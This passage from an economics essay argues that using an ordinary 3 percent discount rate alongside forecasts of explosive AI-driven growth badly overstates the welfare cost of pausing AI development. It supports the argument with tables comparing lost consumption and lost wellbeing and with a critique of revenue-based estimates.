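An analyst who takes a forecast of explosive growth from one source and a discount rate of 3 percent from another can end up assuming an implausibly low η, the elasticity of marginal utility. If ρ, the rate of pure time preference, is 1 percent, a 3 percent discount rate leaves 2 points for the growth term. With growth of 30 percent, η must then be about 0.07. After 30 years, an extra dollar would still be worth 55 percent as much to people 8,100 times richer as it is to people now, before applying pure time preference.

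The next table shows how far this can distort the estimated cost of a pause. It uses the one-year pause from the break-even calculation, which cuts consumption by 24 percent at every later date. The first column of results gives the lost consumption discounted at 3 percent. The others give the loss of wellbeing, calculated directly with ρ at 1 percent and converted into years of today's consumption.

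| Years counted | Lost consumption discounted at 3% | Loss of wellbeing, η = 1 | Loss of wellbeing, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 years | 2.5 years | 0.84 years |
| 20 | 199 years | 4.9 years | 0.89 years |
| 30 | 2,980 years | 7.1 years | 0.89 years |

If η is 1, the ordinary discount rate overstates the cost of a one-year pause about fivefold over ten years and more than 400-fold over 30. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the 30-year estimate at the ordinary rate is $119 million. If an analyst compared this with a value of a statistical life of $10 million, waiting a year would look worse than the immediate death of the whole population.

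Raising the discount rate to 31 percent removes most of the error. With η at 1, the lost consumption over 30 years is worth 6.2 years of today's consumption. Calculating the rate from growth under the pause instead gives 8.2 years, because people would be somewhat poorer and each dollar would matter more to them. Neither estimate matches the correct figure of 7.1 years, because the Ramsey rule cannot give an exact value for a loss as large as 24 percent.

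Uncertainty about growth doesn't justify using the low rate. The 5.3 percent rate for even odds of 2 and 30 percent growth applies to a fixed sum lost in year 30, but the output a pause forgoes depends on how AI would have affected growth. The pause reduces growth only if AI would have sped it up, and in that case the lost output is enormous but would have gone to people who barely need it.

In year 30 alone, the expected loss is about 990 times today's yearly consumption. Discounted at 5.3 percent, that loss is worth 201 years of today's consumption. Discounting the loss within each scenario before averaging, with η = 1, instead gives about a tenth of a year.

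Freeman and Groom found a mild version of this inconsistency in the British government. The Treasury assumed growth of 2 percent when setting its discount rate, while some departments used different growth assumptions to forecast their projects' benefits. Freeman and Groom advised the Treasury to review the rate early if growth forecasts change substantially. They also want explicit welfare analysis of the largest projects, including those that may alter the growth of the whole economy. A pause in AI development would be one of these projects if AI is about to transform growth.

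A low discount rate can be appropriate when an estimate measures gains in the logarithm of income, because the rate then needs no growth term. A study of research funding published by Coefficient Giving measures gains this way and uses a rate of only 0.2 percent a year, so a 50-year lag lowers the returns by about 10 percent.

### A company's losses and society's losses

One defence of ordinary discounting is that shareholders want to know how much money they would lose, and a company's value is not a measure of social welfare. A company that can raise capital at 8 percent should discount its revenue at about that rate, adjusted for risk, whether its customers are rich or poor. The investor behind the $112 trillion estimate wanted to protect a portfolio and predict political opposition to a pause, and marginal utility is irrelevant to both purposes.

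This defence is limited even for a company, because the cost of capital should also rise if explosive growth is coming and investors know it. The investor's own 11 percent forecast reflects this. A company overvalues itself if it forecasts sales in an economy growing by 30 percent a year but discounts them at today's rate.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what society would lose. Some of it would otherwise have gone to businesses that AI displaced, and some would pay for electricity and chips that a pause would free for other uses. But revenue leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. The investor's model estimates that the S&P 500 would immediately lose $20 trillion in value, less than a fifth of the $112 trillion in lost revenue. That fall in value doesn't measure how much worse off people would be either.

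A government might still discount at a market rate because, as Nordhaus argues, money has other uses. *Caring about the Distant Future* gives a dam or a new bus line as the typical project for this method. A bus line barely changes the national growth rate or the return on capital, but a pause could change both. Anyone who argues that the government should reject a pause because of lost revenue is making a claim about social welfare, and has to account for how rich the people losing the money would be.
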